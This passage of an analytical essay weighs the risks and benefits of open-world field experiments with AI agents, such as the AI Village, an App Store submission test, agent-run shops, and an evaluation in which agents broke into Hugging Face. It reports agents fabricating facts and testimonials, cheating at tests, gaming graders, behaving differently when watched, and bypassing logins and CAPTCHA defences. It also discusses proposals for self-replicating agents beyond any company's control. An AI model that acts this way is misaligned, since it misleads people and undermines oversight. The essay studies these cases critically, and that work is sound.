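The argument is strongest for short experiments on common commercial tasks. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, had an agent build an iPhone app, a job that customers routinely give to coding agents. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. Apple also reviews every app before it reaches the public. One more submission therefore seems unlikely to add much risk.

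The argument also works fairly well for the Cosmos Institute's project, whose participants chose their agent much as they would have chosen a commercial assistant. It works because the people most exposed to the agent's mistakes had agreed to use it, and the number of agents in the world hardly matters here.

Whether the AI Village adds little risk depends on what its agents are doing that week. Building a website or playing chess has plenty of commercial precedent. Looking for strangers to contact in pursuit of a vague goal has much less, and the available statistics are weakest there. Irreversible actions of every kind made up only 0.8% of Anthropic's sample, and the study has no separate count of messages that agents decided to send on their own. Even 0.8% of a huge number is a lot of actions, but an email that a company tells its agent to send to an existing customer is poor evidence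 about an email that nobody asked for.

The argument does not cover developers' internal tests, which people sometimes discuss together with field experiments. Its premise about models and safeguards fails for these tests because they can involve unreleased models, and OpenAI has run some with cyber safeguards switched off. The argument would also not cover a field experiment that did either of these things, even if it had few agents and published its logs carefully.

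## The view that experiments create risks commercial use does not

Researchers run field experiments partly to find behaviour that nobody has seen before, which gives them a reason to remove restrictions that would normally prevent it. Companies that sell agents have a reason to keep those restrictions, because customers pay for an agent that does what they expect. If this is right, the long record of commercial agents is weak evidence about the risks of experiments, since most of those agents ran under the usual restrictions.

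Experimenters' own documents support part of this argument. For example, Binksmith explains that the Village's staff try hard not to intervene and often let agents drift from their goal to see how far they will go.

Kapoor and colleagues want to know the most an agent can do under favourable conditions, because abilities that need such conditions today may soon be common. They recommend that people help an agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under study. In their app experiment, they told the agent that it could hand CAPTCHA puzzles over to a person. These puzzles are a nuisance to evaluators, but websites use them to keep automated visitors out, and a person who solves one for an agent defeats that defence.

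Critics also object to the burden on outsiders. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, calls the AI Village an interesting test on the surface, but dislikes that it wastes the time of people who had nothing to do with it. AI Digest had already written about its agents' emails to charities and journalists, mostly discussing the false claims in them. Willison argues that this missed the point, because agents will obviously make mistakes and the real fault was letting them write to strangers without human review. He thinks only a human should decide to take up a stranger's time.

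### Experiments and products compared

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks while twenty researchers tried to break them. The experiment was more contained than the Village because the agents operated on a private chat server, but they had working email accounts and could use outside services. For comparison with commercial products, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agent products as they stood on 31 December 2025.

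| | Experiments | Commercial agents | Does a gap remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Village: broad, new most weeks, sometimes the agents' own choice | The customer's task, which can be as broad as "make money" | Yes, where agents choose the goal |
| Running time and memory | Village: weekdays only (20 hours a week in June 2026), with notes kept indefinitely | Mostly short sessions, but OpenClaw can run all week and keeps memory files | No |
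| Human intervention | Village: a few steering messages a week; app experiment: daily checks | A customer who wants the job done, except in unattended work | Yes |
| Accounts and permissions | Own email accounts; administrator rights on some virtual machines | The user's accounts, and sometimes the user's whole computer | Little at present |
| Safeguards | Village: staff approval for outreach; some official tests: model safeguards off | Often undocumented in public | Unclear for the Village; yes for those tests |
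| Who answers for the agent | A named research team | The customer, the seller or the model's developer | No |
| Is the model on sale? | Yes in the Village, the app experiment and *Agents of Chaos* | Yes | No, unless experimenters get early access |

### Broad goals

An open-ended goal matters because it rules out few actions. If an agent assigned to fix a bug starts writing to strangers, something has clearly gone wrong. But on Christmas Day 2025, the Village's goal was to do random acts of kindness. Willison traced how one agent found the programmer Rob Pike's address in a public code record and emailed him a thank-you note. Pike was furious, but the email fit the goal.

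Broad goals probably also weaken automated checks like Claude Code's auto mode, which looks for actions that go beyond what the user asked for. When a user asks for kindness in general, the check has very little to compare an action with.

Products can take broad goals too. Staufer and colleagues included only agents that could pursue high-level objectives through planning, with "make money" as an example. In practice, this meant reliably making at least three tool calls from a general description of the task, which is a lower bar than the example suggests. The criterion also concerns what a product can do, and most customers may ask for less.

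Some people evidently ask AI to send a lot of email, though. Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, reports a sharp increase in promotional email that looks as if somebody told an AI to find 500 writers and YouTubers, customise a message for each and send it from the user's own account. He infers the prompt from the emails he receives and gives no count. Even so, ordinary users seem to be doing much the same thing people criticised the Village for. Someone did decide to send these emails, as Willison would want, but presumably without thinking about each recipient.

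The remaining difference between experiments and commercial use is that some experiments let agents choose their own goals. AI Digest once gave its agents a week to "Pursue whatever you'd like to", which few customers would pay for. According to AI Digest's timeline, one agent spent that week playing the puzzle game 2048 and another wrote a newsletter. In a similar week in October 2025, the agents made generative art and news digests. None of this sounds dangerous, but a more capable model might choose something else, which is a reason both to run the experiment and to worry about it.

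### Mistakes that last

A longer run gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, and memory allows the mistake to last. A Village agent writes notes for its next session, so a false belief can come back in the prompt looking like an established fact, whereas an agent that starts each task afresh would lose it. Other agents can also pick up the belief from the group chat.

AI Digest's timeline contains some apparent examples. While organising an event in spring 2025, the agents invented an email list of 93 people. Between August and October, they repeatedly blamed "platform bugs" for what were mostly their own mistakes, even as their goals changed several times. At one point they found they couldn't reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported. However, Claude wrote these summaries, and AI Digest warns that they might contain inaccuracies.

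The Village agents' unreliable memory also limits what they can do. Binksmith says that an agent sometimes forgets it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. An agent could forget a long-term plan, good or bad, in the same way.

OpenClaw has largely closed this gap. Shapira and colleagues explain that it keeps a long-term memory file and daily logs, and by default prompts the agent every 30 minutes to work through a checklist. An OpenClaw agent left running continuously is available 168 hours a week, whereas the Village runs only on weekdays and gave its agents 20 hours a week in June 2026.

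The agents in *Agents of Chaos* rarely if ever used the checklist or scheduled tasks to pursue a goal on their own. They kept asking people for detailed instructions, and one did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. The scheduling software was faulty for part of the study, but the team saw no change in the agents' behavior after fixing it. This suggests that features that seem dangerous may make little difference if the model doesn't use them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and newer models might behave differently.

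### Nobody waiting for the result

A customer tends to notice an agent's mistake because they need the result, but an experiment often has no one in that position. In the app experiment, Apple's review form had a field for a phone number, and the agent invented one instead of asking the team. Kapoor and colleagues checked the agent's progress every day but discovered the invented number only when they later read the logs. Someone publishing their own app might have noticed sooner, since they would want Apple to be able to reach them.

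The experiment may even have encouraged the invention. The team had told the agent they would judge it on avoidable human inputs, and they suspect this gave it a reason to avoid visibly asking for help.

Commercial agents also increasingly work while nobody is watching. But the owner of an overnight job usually checks the result in the morning and wants to correct whatever went wrong, whereas AI Digest's staff may deliberately leave a mistake alone. This is the clearest difference in the table, and it is hard to remove without giving up the research, because an experimenter who corrects every mistake cannot find out what happens when mistakes go uncorrected.

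Even when staff intervene, agents may not follow their instructions. During a week of debates in September 2025, a Village staff member repeatedly told the agents to focus on debating, but they kept cataloguing bugs, according to AI Digest's timeline.

This gap mainly concerns experiments on undirected behaviour. In *Agents of Chaos*, people started most of the agents' actions, and Kapoor and colleagues had a definite result in mind. An argument that relies on there being no customer applies much less to either experiment than to the Village.

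### Permissions and accounts

The app experiment's agent had administrator rights and could see the screen and control the interface. Shapira and colleagues gave their agents unrestricted use of the command line, in some cases with administrator rights, and let them edit their own operating instructions. The danger of such access depends on what is on the computer, and both teams used virtual machines, which kept the agents away from anyone's personal files. When someone installs OpenClaw on a home computer, the agent can by default reach all the files, credentials and services there. It can also rewrite its own instructions, which is a standard feature of the product. An ordinary user may therefore expose more than either research team did.

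For outsiders, it matters more whether an agent can contact them. Binksmith replied to Willison that agents cannot run a shop or organise an event without some way to interact with the real world, so AI Digest gives each of them a Google Workspace account. Willison first thought AI Digest should disable the accounts instead of telling the agents not to send unsolicited email, but then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could register for another webmail service.

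The agents in *Agents of Chaos* needed significant human help to open accounts with the email service ProtonMail. An experimenter who supplies a working account is therefore giving the agent something it might have struggled to get alone. A customer who connects an agent to their own inbox does the same, and it makes little difference to the recipient of an email whether an experimenter or a customer gave the agent access.

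The gap could widen if experimenters give agents the capabilities some supporters want. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, says that the Village was in significant part his idea. In an appendix to *My pitch for the AI Village*, he asks for agents that have a form of bank account, rewrite their own scaffolds and start copies of themselves. He would eventually like some agents to run on open-weight models on their own hardware, where no model company could stop them by cutting off access.

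Kokotajlo thinks agents would struggle to misbehave with money because the Village records everything, although he admits that someone might trick or scam them. AI Digest was more cautious. A team member commented that the agents would probably leak their account details, and that one had just tweeted its own Twitter password. Binksmith's list of what the agents had in June 2026 does not include a bank account. Private users may already have let agents handle money, if the email Schneier received from an agent trying to turn $4.75 into $10 was genuine.

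### Safeguards

The app experiment used OpenClaw's default settings except for its prompts, a shorter interval between checks and deeper access to the machine. Kapoor and colleagues knew about OpenClaw's security risks and accepted them to find the limits of what an agent could do. They expected the same risks to discourage others from deploying such software. This is perhaps the critics' best documentary evidence, because the team knowingly ran something they thought a cautious company might avoid. Their precautions were the virtual machine, the daily checks and a rule that a person had to approve the app's public release. Many ordinary OpenClaw users presumably take fewer precautions.

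Some official tests differ much more from commercial use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested a model with its developer's cyber safeguards switched off, a version ordinary customers can't get. This difference doesn't apply to the Village, which keeps those safeguards on.

Companies publish so little about their products that it is difficult to say whether the Village has weaker safeguards than a typical product. Staufer and colleagues looked for 240 pieces of safety-related information across the 30 products and found no public information for 135 of the 240. Only four products came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. The products may have safeguards that the companies haven't disclosed, since the researchers relied on public documents and didn't test the products. They gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four provided substantive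 comments. These findings don't give either side of the debate a reliable commercial standard to compare the Village against.

The Village's approval step probably now makes it stricter about outreach than much commercial use, provided the agents follow it. Nobody seems to have checked each of the emails Sloan describes. Willison's objection was fair when he made it, but it now applies better to those emails.

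### Responsibility and unreleased models

Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who sets it up and can revoke its permissions, from the provider, which supplies the model. A commercial agent's owner is usually a customer, while an experimental agent's owner is the research team, which is often easier for a stranger to find. The email to Pike included the AI Village's name and web address, and a warning that he was dealing with an AI system. By default, most products in the Index do not tell users or third parties that they are AI.

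However, the sender's name on Pike's email was "Claude Opus 4.5", and Willison saw comments from people who were outraged at Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment. He called the sender's name a bad design choice. Putting the project's name first would easily fix it.

All three experiments used models that were already available, so anyone could have given the same models similar tasks. This could change. Kapoor and colleagues want developers to give outside evaluators access to models before release, along with legal protection for safety research. That would help evaluators warn people earlier, but a field experiment that used this access would put a model on the open internet before there was any commercial record to compare it with.

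### Less careful imitators

An experiment can also add risk by influencing what other people do. When Kokotajlo posted his pitch on the forum LessWrong, one commenter predicted that a successful Village would inspire copycats who did not care about safety at all. Under the two-worlds definition, the risk from these copycats would count towards the Village's marginal risk only if they would not have run their agents anyway.

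Kokotajlo replied to the comment, "This is indeed my main concern", but then discussed AI developers, whom the comment had also mentioned, and did not say how he would deal with imitators. His fictional account of how the Village might succeed includes several rival villages by early 2027, and later an independent one whose agents run their own servers. He presents these as interesting developments, but the commenter would probably see them as the problem.

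The best reply is that people no longer need the Village to give them the idea of running an autonomous agent. OpenClaw is free and already includes memory, scheduled activity and messaging. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of opening, according to Shapira and colleagues, though some may have been inactive. Now that anyone can run an autonomous agent at home, one more demonstration probably has little effect. This was less true in 2025, when the commenter made the prediction.

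Publishing detailed instructions for abuse might add more risk than giving people the idea. Kapoor and colleagues spent about eight person-hours and $50 preparing their app experiment, and they point out that a spammer would need to do this preparation only once to submit many apps. They told Apple's security team four weeks before publishing, which gave the company some time to prepare. AI Digest could do the same for any platform where its agents find a new kind of abuse.

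### Measurements that help developers

The same commenter argued that capability evaluations are probably harmful by default, because developers can use them as a target. A developer needs a task that it can repeat cheaply and score the same way each time. It can then change its model, rerun the task and keep whatever raises the score. An evaluation meant to warn people about capable agents would then help to produce them. The commenter thought evaluators should at least make sure AI companies never have direct access to the test.

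Kapoor and colleagues describe the same process in their criticism of benchmarks. Any task that evaluators specify precisely enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to optimise for, and some software for running benchmarks can also be used to train models. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's pitch gave the example of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, which the commenter thought had set off the progress of the past decade.

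Kokotajlo had already written that helping developers go faster was the main way the Village could do more harm than good. His first defence is that one could make the same objection to METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, or to any other serious evaluator. He argues that people who approve of METR should therefore probably approve of the Village. This defence works only for people who approve of METR. The commenter who mentioned ImageNet did not, and replied that other harmful evaluations were part of the problem and no excuse for another.

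Kokotajlo also proposes a reversal test. If it is bad for the public to learn more about what AI can do, then perhaps it would be good for the public to learn less. He asks whether he should try to suppress this information or tell AI companies to keep quiet about it. He expects most people to say no, and concludes that they should not object to the Village producing more of this information. He calls this "a leap of faith in humanity", because developers will learn from the same information as everyone else.

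The first commenter disagreed that the two cases were equivalent. Building a repeatable test does more than publish what is already known, because it also gives developers feedback on each change they make. Someone can consistently want companies to be open about their models' abilities and still oppose a new test that those companies can run every night. The reversal test therefore supports publishing what the Village finds, but it does not settle whether someone should build a larger and more standardised Village.

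The commenter was unsure how much the present Village has this problem. It probably has little of it, because goals change every week or so, the agents affect one another, and nobody scores the Village as a whole. Kapoor and colleagues list poor reproducibility and poor comparability between agents among the weaknesses of open-world evaluations. Those weaknesses make such evaluations inconvenient to train against. Their app experiment took ten days and cost about $1,000 for one result, which is a slow and expensive way to find out whether a change to a model has worked.

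The Village has come closer to a repeatable test at least once. In July 2025, AI Digest asked the agents to design a benchmark for open-ended goals and try it on themselves. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents spent two weeks mostly writing documentation before staff told them to start testing. A version with automatic scoring would be much more useful to developers.

Published transcripts are a more immediate concern. Developers already have far more data from their own customers, but much of it is private or fragmentary. The Village offers over a year of complete records of agents getting stuck, which a developer could study or perhaps use for training. AI Digest could share the transcripts only with vetted researchers, but then the public would find it harder to check what its agents did.

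## The view that without open-world study society learns only from deployment

Supporters of field experiments can accept that an experiment adds some risk and still want it to go ahead. They argue that some agent behavior appears only over long runs among real services and real people. Agents will end up in those conditions anyway, because companies increasingly sell them for long and lightly supervised work. Supporters would rather have each new problem first met by a research team that keeps records and publishes them, since a customer may not notice the problem and a bystander may never learn where it came from. Axel Backlund, a co-founder of Andon Labs, briefly makes this case in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, saying that his company wants to know how models behave in situations "that we think will happen a lot in the future".

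If this view is right, an experiment can have a negative marginal risk, but only if it encounters the problem before ordinary users do, the researchers notice the problem and publish in time, and somebody acts on what they publish.

Once a model is on sale, researchers have difficulty finding problems before customers do. They mostly do it by giving the agent more time, freedom or resources than customers do, which is what critics object to. An experiment that copied ordinary use would probably be safer, but it would also provide less early warning.

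### Benchmarks and early warning

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can simultaneously overstate and understate what agents can do. Scores are too high when test questions leak into training data, or when developers train on tasks that closely resemble the test. A benchmark can also reward the wrong behavior. Always guessing, for example, raises a model's score on multiple-choice medical questions but makes it worse at supporting clinical decisions.

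Benchmark scores understate an agent's ability when it fails for an incidental reason, such as a CAPTCHA or a rate limit. With hundreds of tasks, nobody can step in to get it past such obstacles. Cost also limits what benchmarks can test. Anthropic's C compiler project cost about $20,000, and no benchmark could include hundreds of tasks of that size.

The case for early warning is that AI spreads through the economy more slowly than its abilities improve, so some time passes between when an agent first manages a task under favourable conditions and when anyone can have it done cheaply. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to use that time to prepare. For example, they say Anthropic's work on software vulnerabilities discovered by AI could spur operators of critical infrastructure to adopt AI for defence. This is a hope, and the work is not among the ten open-world evaluations they survey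 in detail.

Kokotajlo made a broader case for the AI Village in 2025. He calls it a qualitative benchmark for what agents can do and what they tend to do when left alone. He compares it to a row of pictures that successive versions of the image generator Midjourney made from the same prompt, which he says show progress more clearly than test scores or the company's revenue. He hopes that as people pay more attention to AI, they will uncover more evidence that it is becoming powerful and that nobody knows how to control it, which will lead people to pay still more attention. He expected to learn about as much from the Village over the next few years as from METR, whose benchmarks he considers the most important for measuring progress towards human-level AI.

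The Village's early results were modest. Its four agents raised $2,000 for charity, then organised an event in San Francisco that 23 people attended. The agents failed to secure a venue in time, so the event took place in a park.

One reader doubted that such scenes would alarm anybody, because most people see only a snapshot and may conclude that agents are useless. This worry seems fair. Claude was stuck in one area for about 80 hours in a Pokémon game that Anthropic streamed in February 2025, and Kapoor and colleagues note that most children finish the whole game in about 25. The Midjourney comparison works only for someone who sees the whole row, and few people will follow the Village for years. Researchers may follow it that long, so Kokotajlo's argument is more convincing about scientific understanding than about public opinion.

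Another reader thought that AI already had enough hype, and that donors who wanted a slowdown should fund advocacy for one directly. Kokotajlo replied that most of the value lay elsewhere, but also called public awareness his main source of hope.

### An app taken through Apple's review

Kapoor and colleagues offer the app experiment, the first in a planned series called CRUX, as an example of early warning. Researchers had often tested whether agents can write code, but much less often whether they can get it published. Publishing an iPhone app involves security certificates, a privacy policy at a public web address, screenshots, questionnaires and reviewers whom the developer doesn't control. The team told an agent to build a simple app and do everything needed to publish it, except the steps that Apple requires a person to perform. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw on a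 virtual Mac, with accounts for GitHub, Gmail and Apple's developer programme. The team would count the run as a success if Apple published the app, and would also record how often someone had to help.

They rehearsed twice without submitting anything, to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy online, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later, and it went on sale.

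Of the roughly $1,000 total, development and submission cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. The team had configured the software to wake the agent every five minutes. Partway through, without being asked, the agent began handing the checks to subagents (helpers it can start for a single job) and keeping shorter daily notes. The running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400.

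People intervened five times. The team attributes four of these to Apple's rules or faulty infrastructure: a restart after OpenClaw crashed, the approval of the public release, and security dialogs in which Apple blocks simulated clicks. The other was avoidable, since the agent asked for help after losing track of Apple account login details that the team had already supplied. It then found an access key stored on the machine and carried on without logging in.

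The team later found the agent's invented phone number in the logs. It came from a range reserved for fiction. A benchmark that checked only whether Apple published the app would have recorded a success. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the agent asked about the missing login details but not about the phone number, and that it is hard to predict whether an agent will ask or make something up. Apple's reviewers also missed a sound switch that does nothing and obvious formatting errors in the app's store screenshot.

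This is good evidence that an agent could do nearly the whole job in spring 2026. But Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the run doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection.

The warning may have come late. The team gave Apple four weeks' notice of the spam risk, but it is unclear whether Apple changed anything in response. Kapoor and colleagues also cite reports from March 2026 that App Store reviews had slowed, possibly because more developers were using coding agents. If that was the cause, Apple was already dealing with a milder form of the problem. But the number of new apps was still well below its 2016 peak, so the larger surge may not have arrived yet. Either way, the experiment placed very little burden on outsiders, and even a small chance that it helped Apple prepare would probably justify one extra app in the review queue.

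### Shops run by agents

Project Vend exposed more people to an agent's mistakes, and each phase reached people less involved in the research. Anthropic describes the original shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money running the shop. Staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

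Anthropic's report on the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company and Andon Labs tried to fix this. They moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, gave it better tools, and opened machines in New York and London. After these changes, the business had few weeks in which it lost money.

Simple new instructions that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request were among the most effective changes. They led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits. Adding an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped much less. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic suggests the business may have started making money in spite of its chief executive,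 which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

That is a useful warning for anyone planning to have one agent supervise another. A company that discovered this in its own business might have no reason to tell anyone. However, the two companies kept changing the set-up, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

Some of the mistakes would have been hard to predict. A staff member offered a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Anthropic says that simulations "only get you so far" and that Vend exposed the company to the variety of unexpected situations an autonomous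 agent can create.

This example is the strongest support for open-world study. Staff stopped these mistakes before anyone was harmed, Claudius could not buy anything without a person, and most of the people trying to trick it were Anthropic employees having fun. When they lost interest, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try. Reporters there manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

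*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the office experiment grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. One is Andon Market, a public shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 with a three-year lease. Kapoor and colleagues count it as Vend's third phase, although Andon Labs runs it and Anthropic seems to be mainly a supplier. The shop's agent, Luna, manages the bank account, email, purchasing, prices, security cameras and staff rotas.

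etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), citing other German media, reports that just over $60,000 of the shop's $100,000 budget remained after five months. Revenue was about $20,000, and Andon Labs owed Anthropic about the same amount for the model. If the revenue went back into the budget, the shop had spent about $60,000, a third of it on AI. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25.

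Luna's employees have more at stake than Anthropic's staff did. The agent was generous with days off and let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. But according to etailment, Andon Labs had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law unless the workers watched out for it themselves. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed someone who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after forgetting the attendance policy it had written. Many employers would dismiss someone who was late that often, but employees still need to know which rules apply, and a manager that forgets the rules can't tell them.

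The experiment is supposed to spare other people from learning from bad experiences, and future workers could benefit if employers or lawmakers learn from it. But the workers in the shop are bearing some of the risk now. Andon Labs' staff can at least overrule Luna when they notice a problem, which a small business using the same technology might not do.

Lukas Petersson, the company's other co-founder, says that more ruthless models made more money in tests. This may be the most important warning, because competition would push shop owners towards those models, but it came from tests and not from the shop. There is also little time to act on any of these lessons. Slashdot reports that in September 2026, five months after the shop opened, Andon Labs announced that it was opening up its platform, so the company that studies AI shopkeepers may also help to spread them.

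### AI Digest's claim about the Hugging Face incident

The boldest recent claim for field experiments came from AI Digest. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. AI Digest argued at the end of August that many of the dynamics could have been predicted from the Village, and that its own staff were much less surprised than most people. It went through OpenAI's report and matched the agents' behaviour with things it had seen:

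| Behaviour in OpenAI's report | AI Digest's experience in the Village | Was this before July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents organised around a leader | Some models appoint themselves leader, DeepSeek-V3.2 most of all | Unclear |
| Groups chose their own goals | GPT agents left an election to run an infrastructure team for it | Yes, January 2026 |
| Agents cheated to score well | o3 cheated at a personality test, and GPT-5.5 at Wordle | Yes for o3 (2025); unclear for GPT-5.5 |
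| Agents reasoned about how to game the grader | Many agents did so when told to maximise a result | Unclear (summer 2026) |
| Agents left notes that others used | Agents wrote guides for agents that had yet to arrive | Unclear |
| Agents accepted questionable instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 instantly agreed to GPT-5.5's inadequate plan for training a leader | Probably |
| Time pressure changed priorities | Not studied, though some agents kept checking the clock | No clear match |
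| Impossible tasks led to desperate strategies | Not seen | No |
| Agents served the group over their stated goals | Not seen, though it may be somewhere in the data | No |

AI Digest concedes that hindsight makes this easy and that it picked the observations that fit. It deserves credit for including the failures, but they matter a great deal, because impossible tasks and loyalty to the group help explain why the agents went as far as they did. Knowing that agents sometimes elect a leader or cheat at Wordle would not have led anyone to expect a break-in at another company.

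The Village could even have been falsely reassuring. AI Digest had asked its agents to reduce global poverty and suffering, which was impossible for them, and none of them overstepped. Somebody watching in June might have concluded that impossible tasks are fairly safe. AI Digest's explanation is that nobody rewards or selects its agents for success, and that the agents probably know this. If so, the Village lacks one of the main pressures behind the incident, and running it for longer would not add it.

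Gemini 2.5 Pro is a partial exception. It seems to find almost every task impossible, and AI Digest thinks its despair did lead to bad behaviour, but one unusual model is weak evidence for a theory about the others.

Some of the relevant observations were public well before July. In 2025, a member of AI Digest's team described cheating in a race between Wikipedia pages and said that o3 had falsely claimed to have won a leadership election. In May 2026, Kapoor and colleagues, including a member of AI Digest, warned about unsolicited emails and advised real-time monitoring. Their advice was sound, but they addressed it to people who run open-world evaluations, and it included no prediction that a large group of agents would coordinate an attack.

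The cheating was also known from other sources, and Kapoor and colleagues cite a 2025 publication on agents that cheat in evaluations by the US standards agency NIST. The Village is more likely to contribute new findings about how agents interact, such as groups splitting off or agents quickly agreeing to bad plans. No developer appears to have said publicly that it changed its internal tests because of the Village. AI Digest also admits that it has more data than it can process, so warnings in the transcripts may go unnoticed.

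Unsolicited email is a fairer test of the early-warning argument, because the Village did encounter that problem early. AI Digest says its agents became able to contact people on their own in autumn 2025. It tightened their instructions that winter. The Village also described the problem in public, but other people's agents kept writing to strangers. By September 2026, Schneier was publishing similar emails from agents that apparently belonged to private individuals. It also took an angry bystander, Pike, to make the objection clear.

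### Single runs

Most open-world evaluations are run once, and a single success is weak evidence of reliability, since an agent that succeeds one time in twenty will sometimes succeed on its first attempt. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limitation and say such evaluations are for finding out what an agent can do at all. They recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget, or the chance of at least one success in many attempts, when researchers have the resources to measure it.

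This answer works well for capabilities. If one agent gets an app through Apple's review, spammers can try many times. It works less well for harmful tendencies, where the question is often how rare they are, because a small experiment will usually miss rare behaviour. Suppose one agent in a thousand would do something drastic in a certain situation, and each agent acts independently. A group of 27, the size of the main Village, would contain no such agent about 97% of the time. A group of 1,200, roughly the number in OpenAI's evaluation, would contain at least one about 70% of the time. Agents that read one another's messages may not act independently, which could make it even harder to predict a large group's behaviour from a small one.

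Nobody can repeat these experiments exactly either. Websites change, and a later agent may find the answer to an earlier experiment online. Two runs of the same agent can also differ more than different agents do. Kapoor and colleagues accept this in exchange for realism, because the standardisation that makes a benchmark repeatable also makes it a worse guide to the real world. They published their complete logs so that others could check their conclusions, but they warn that logs of long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (word fragments) and that any reading of them will miss things. They found that almost every published open-world evaluation lacked at least one basic element, such as public logs or a record of when people helped the agent, and often the only account of an evaluation comes from the people who ran it.

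Help from outsiders can also distort the results. The Village's agents once asked to hold their event at Lighthaven, a venue popular with people who work on AI safety. Lighthaven declined, partly because an event there would have felt less genuine than one at an ordinary venue. AI Digest said it did want to see what the agents could do without extra help, but argued that working out whom to ask is a skill worth observing. That is reasonable, as long as nobody takes the result as evidence of how agents would fare with indifferent strangers.

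### Agents that know they are in a study

Recent models often recognise when someone is testing them and may behave differently. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was in an evaluation. They argue that hiding this from capable models is becoming impractical, and that future agents may read about the project online anyway. They also say that the agent's awareness matters little in a test of ability, because an agent that gets an app published has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation.

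That defence doesn't apply to the phone number. Whether an agent invents information or asks for help depends on how it tends to behave, and the team suspects that its own instructions encouraged the agent to invent the number. The finding shows that the agent will sometimes make up a number, but not how often it would do so for an ordinary customer.

The Village depends much more on findings of this kind. Its agents work in public with a helpdesk address in their prompts, so they have many clues that people are watching. Bad behaviour under those conditions is informative because it happened despite the audience, but good behaviour is harder to interpret. For instance, AI Digest reports that agents based on GPT-5.6 have started writing themselves stricter rules against bothering people than the staff's own. They might be just as careful when working for a customer, or they might have learned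 what the Village's staff want to see.

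## What has gone wrong in experiments, in commercial use and in developers' tests

The most serious known cases of AI agents attacking outsiders on their own initiative come from security tests, mostly ones that AI companies had meant to keep contained. Field experiments have mainly wasted strangers' time and tried their patience. Commercial agents have destroyed their owners' data, and spies have used them for break-ins. This record doesn't reliably show how dangerous each setting is, however, because the public hears far more about some settings than others.

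### The AI Village's emails

Over two weeks in autumn 2025, four Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky's account for AI Digest, explains that only a few dozen emails reached anyone because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

Many of the false claims began with one rejection. The agents had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International turned it down in two replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The agents exaggerated this as they repeated it, until Claude Opus 4.1 was telling other charities that Heifer was deploying the tool globally, even though Opus 4.1's own notes still recorded the rejection. In emails promoting a puzzle game, the agents made up teacher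 testimonials and player numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, as all seven of its emails were truthful.

Heifer was the only charity that answered the emails about the tool, so the claims probably misled few people. AI Digest found the problem in its own logs and published it in November, but didn't tell the agents to stop.

On Christmas Day, Claude Opus 4.5 sent thank-you notes to the well-known programmers Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike in about half an hour, then began looking for a fourth. Willison reconstructed this from the Village's public transcripts. He also found a note from GPT-5.2 to the Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches programming.

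After Pike's furious reply, AI Digest added an instruction to the agents' prompts not to send unsolicited email. Binksmith told Willison that the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently, and that the emails had probably wasted very little time. He conceded that AI Digest should probably have given this instruction when the agents first wrote to charities. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking mocked Binksmith's defence that it is "generally valuable and important" to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. By June 2026, the agents could contact strangers again, but only if staff approved the message first.

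The emails themselves did little damage. The worst harm to an individual in a field experiment may be that a worker at Andon Market lost their job.

### A government test with the internet switched on

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a much more dangerous test, which gave agents security challenges on simulated networks, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block attacks. These choices make the test closer to a field experiment than to a contained one, although AISI expected the agents to use the internet to download tools, not to contact anyone.

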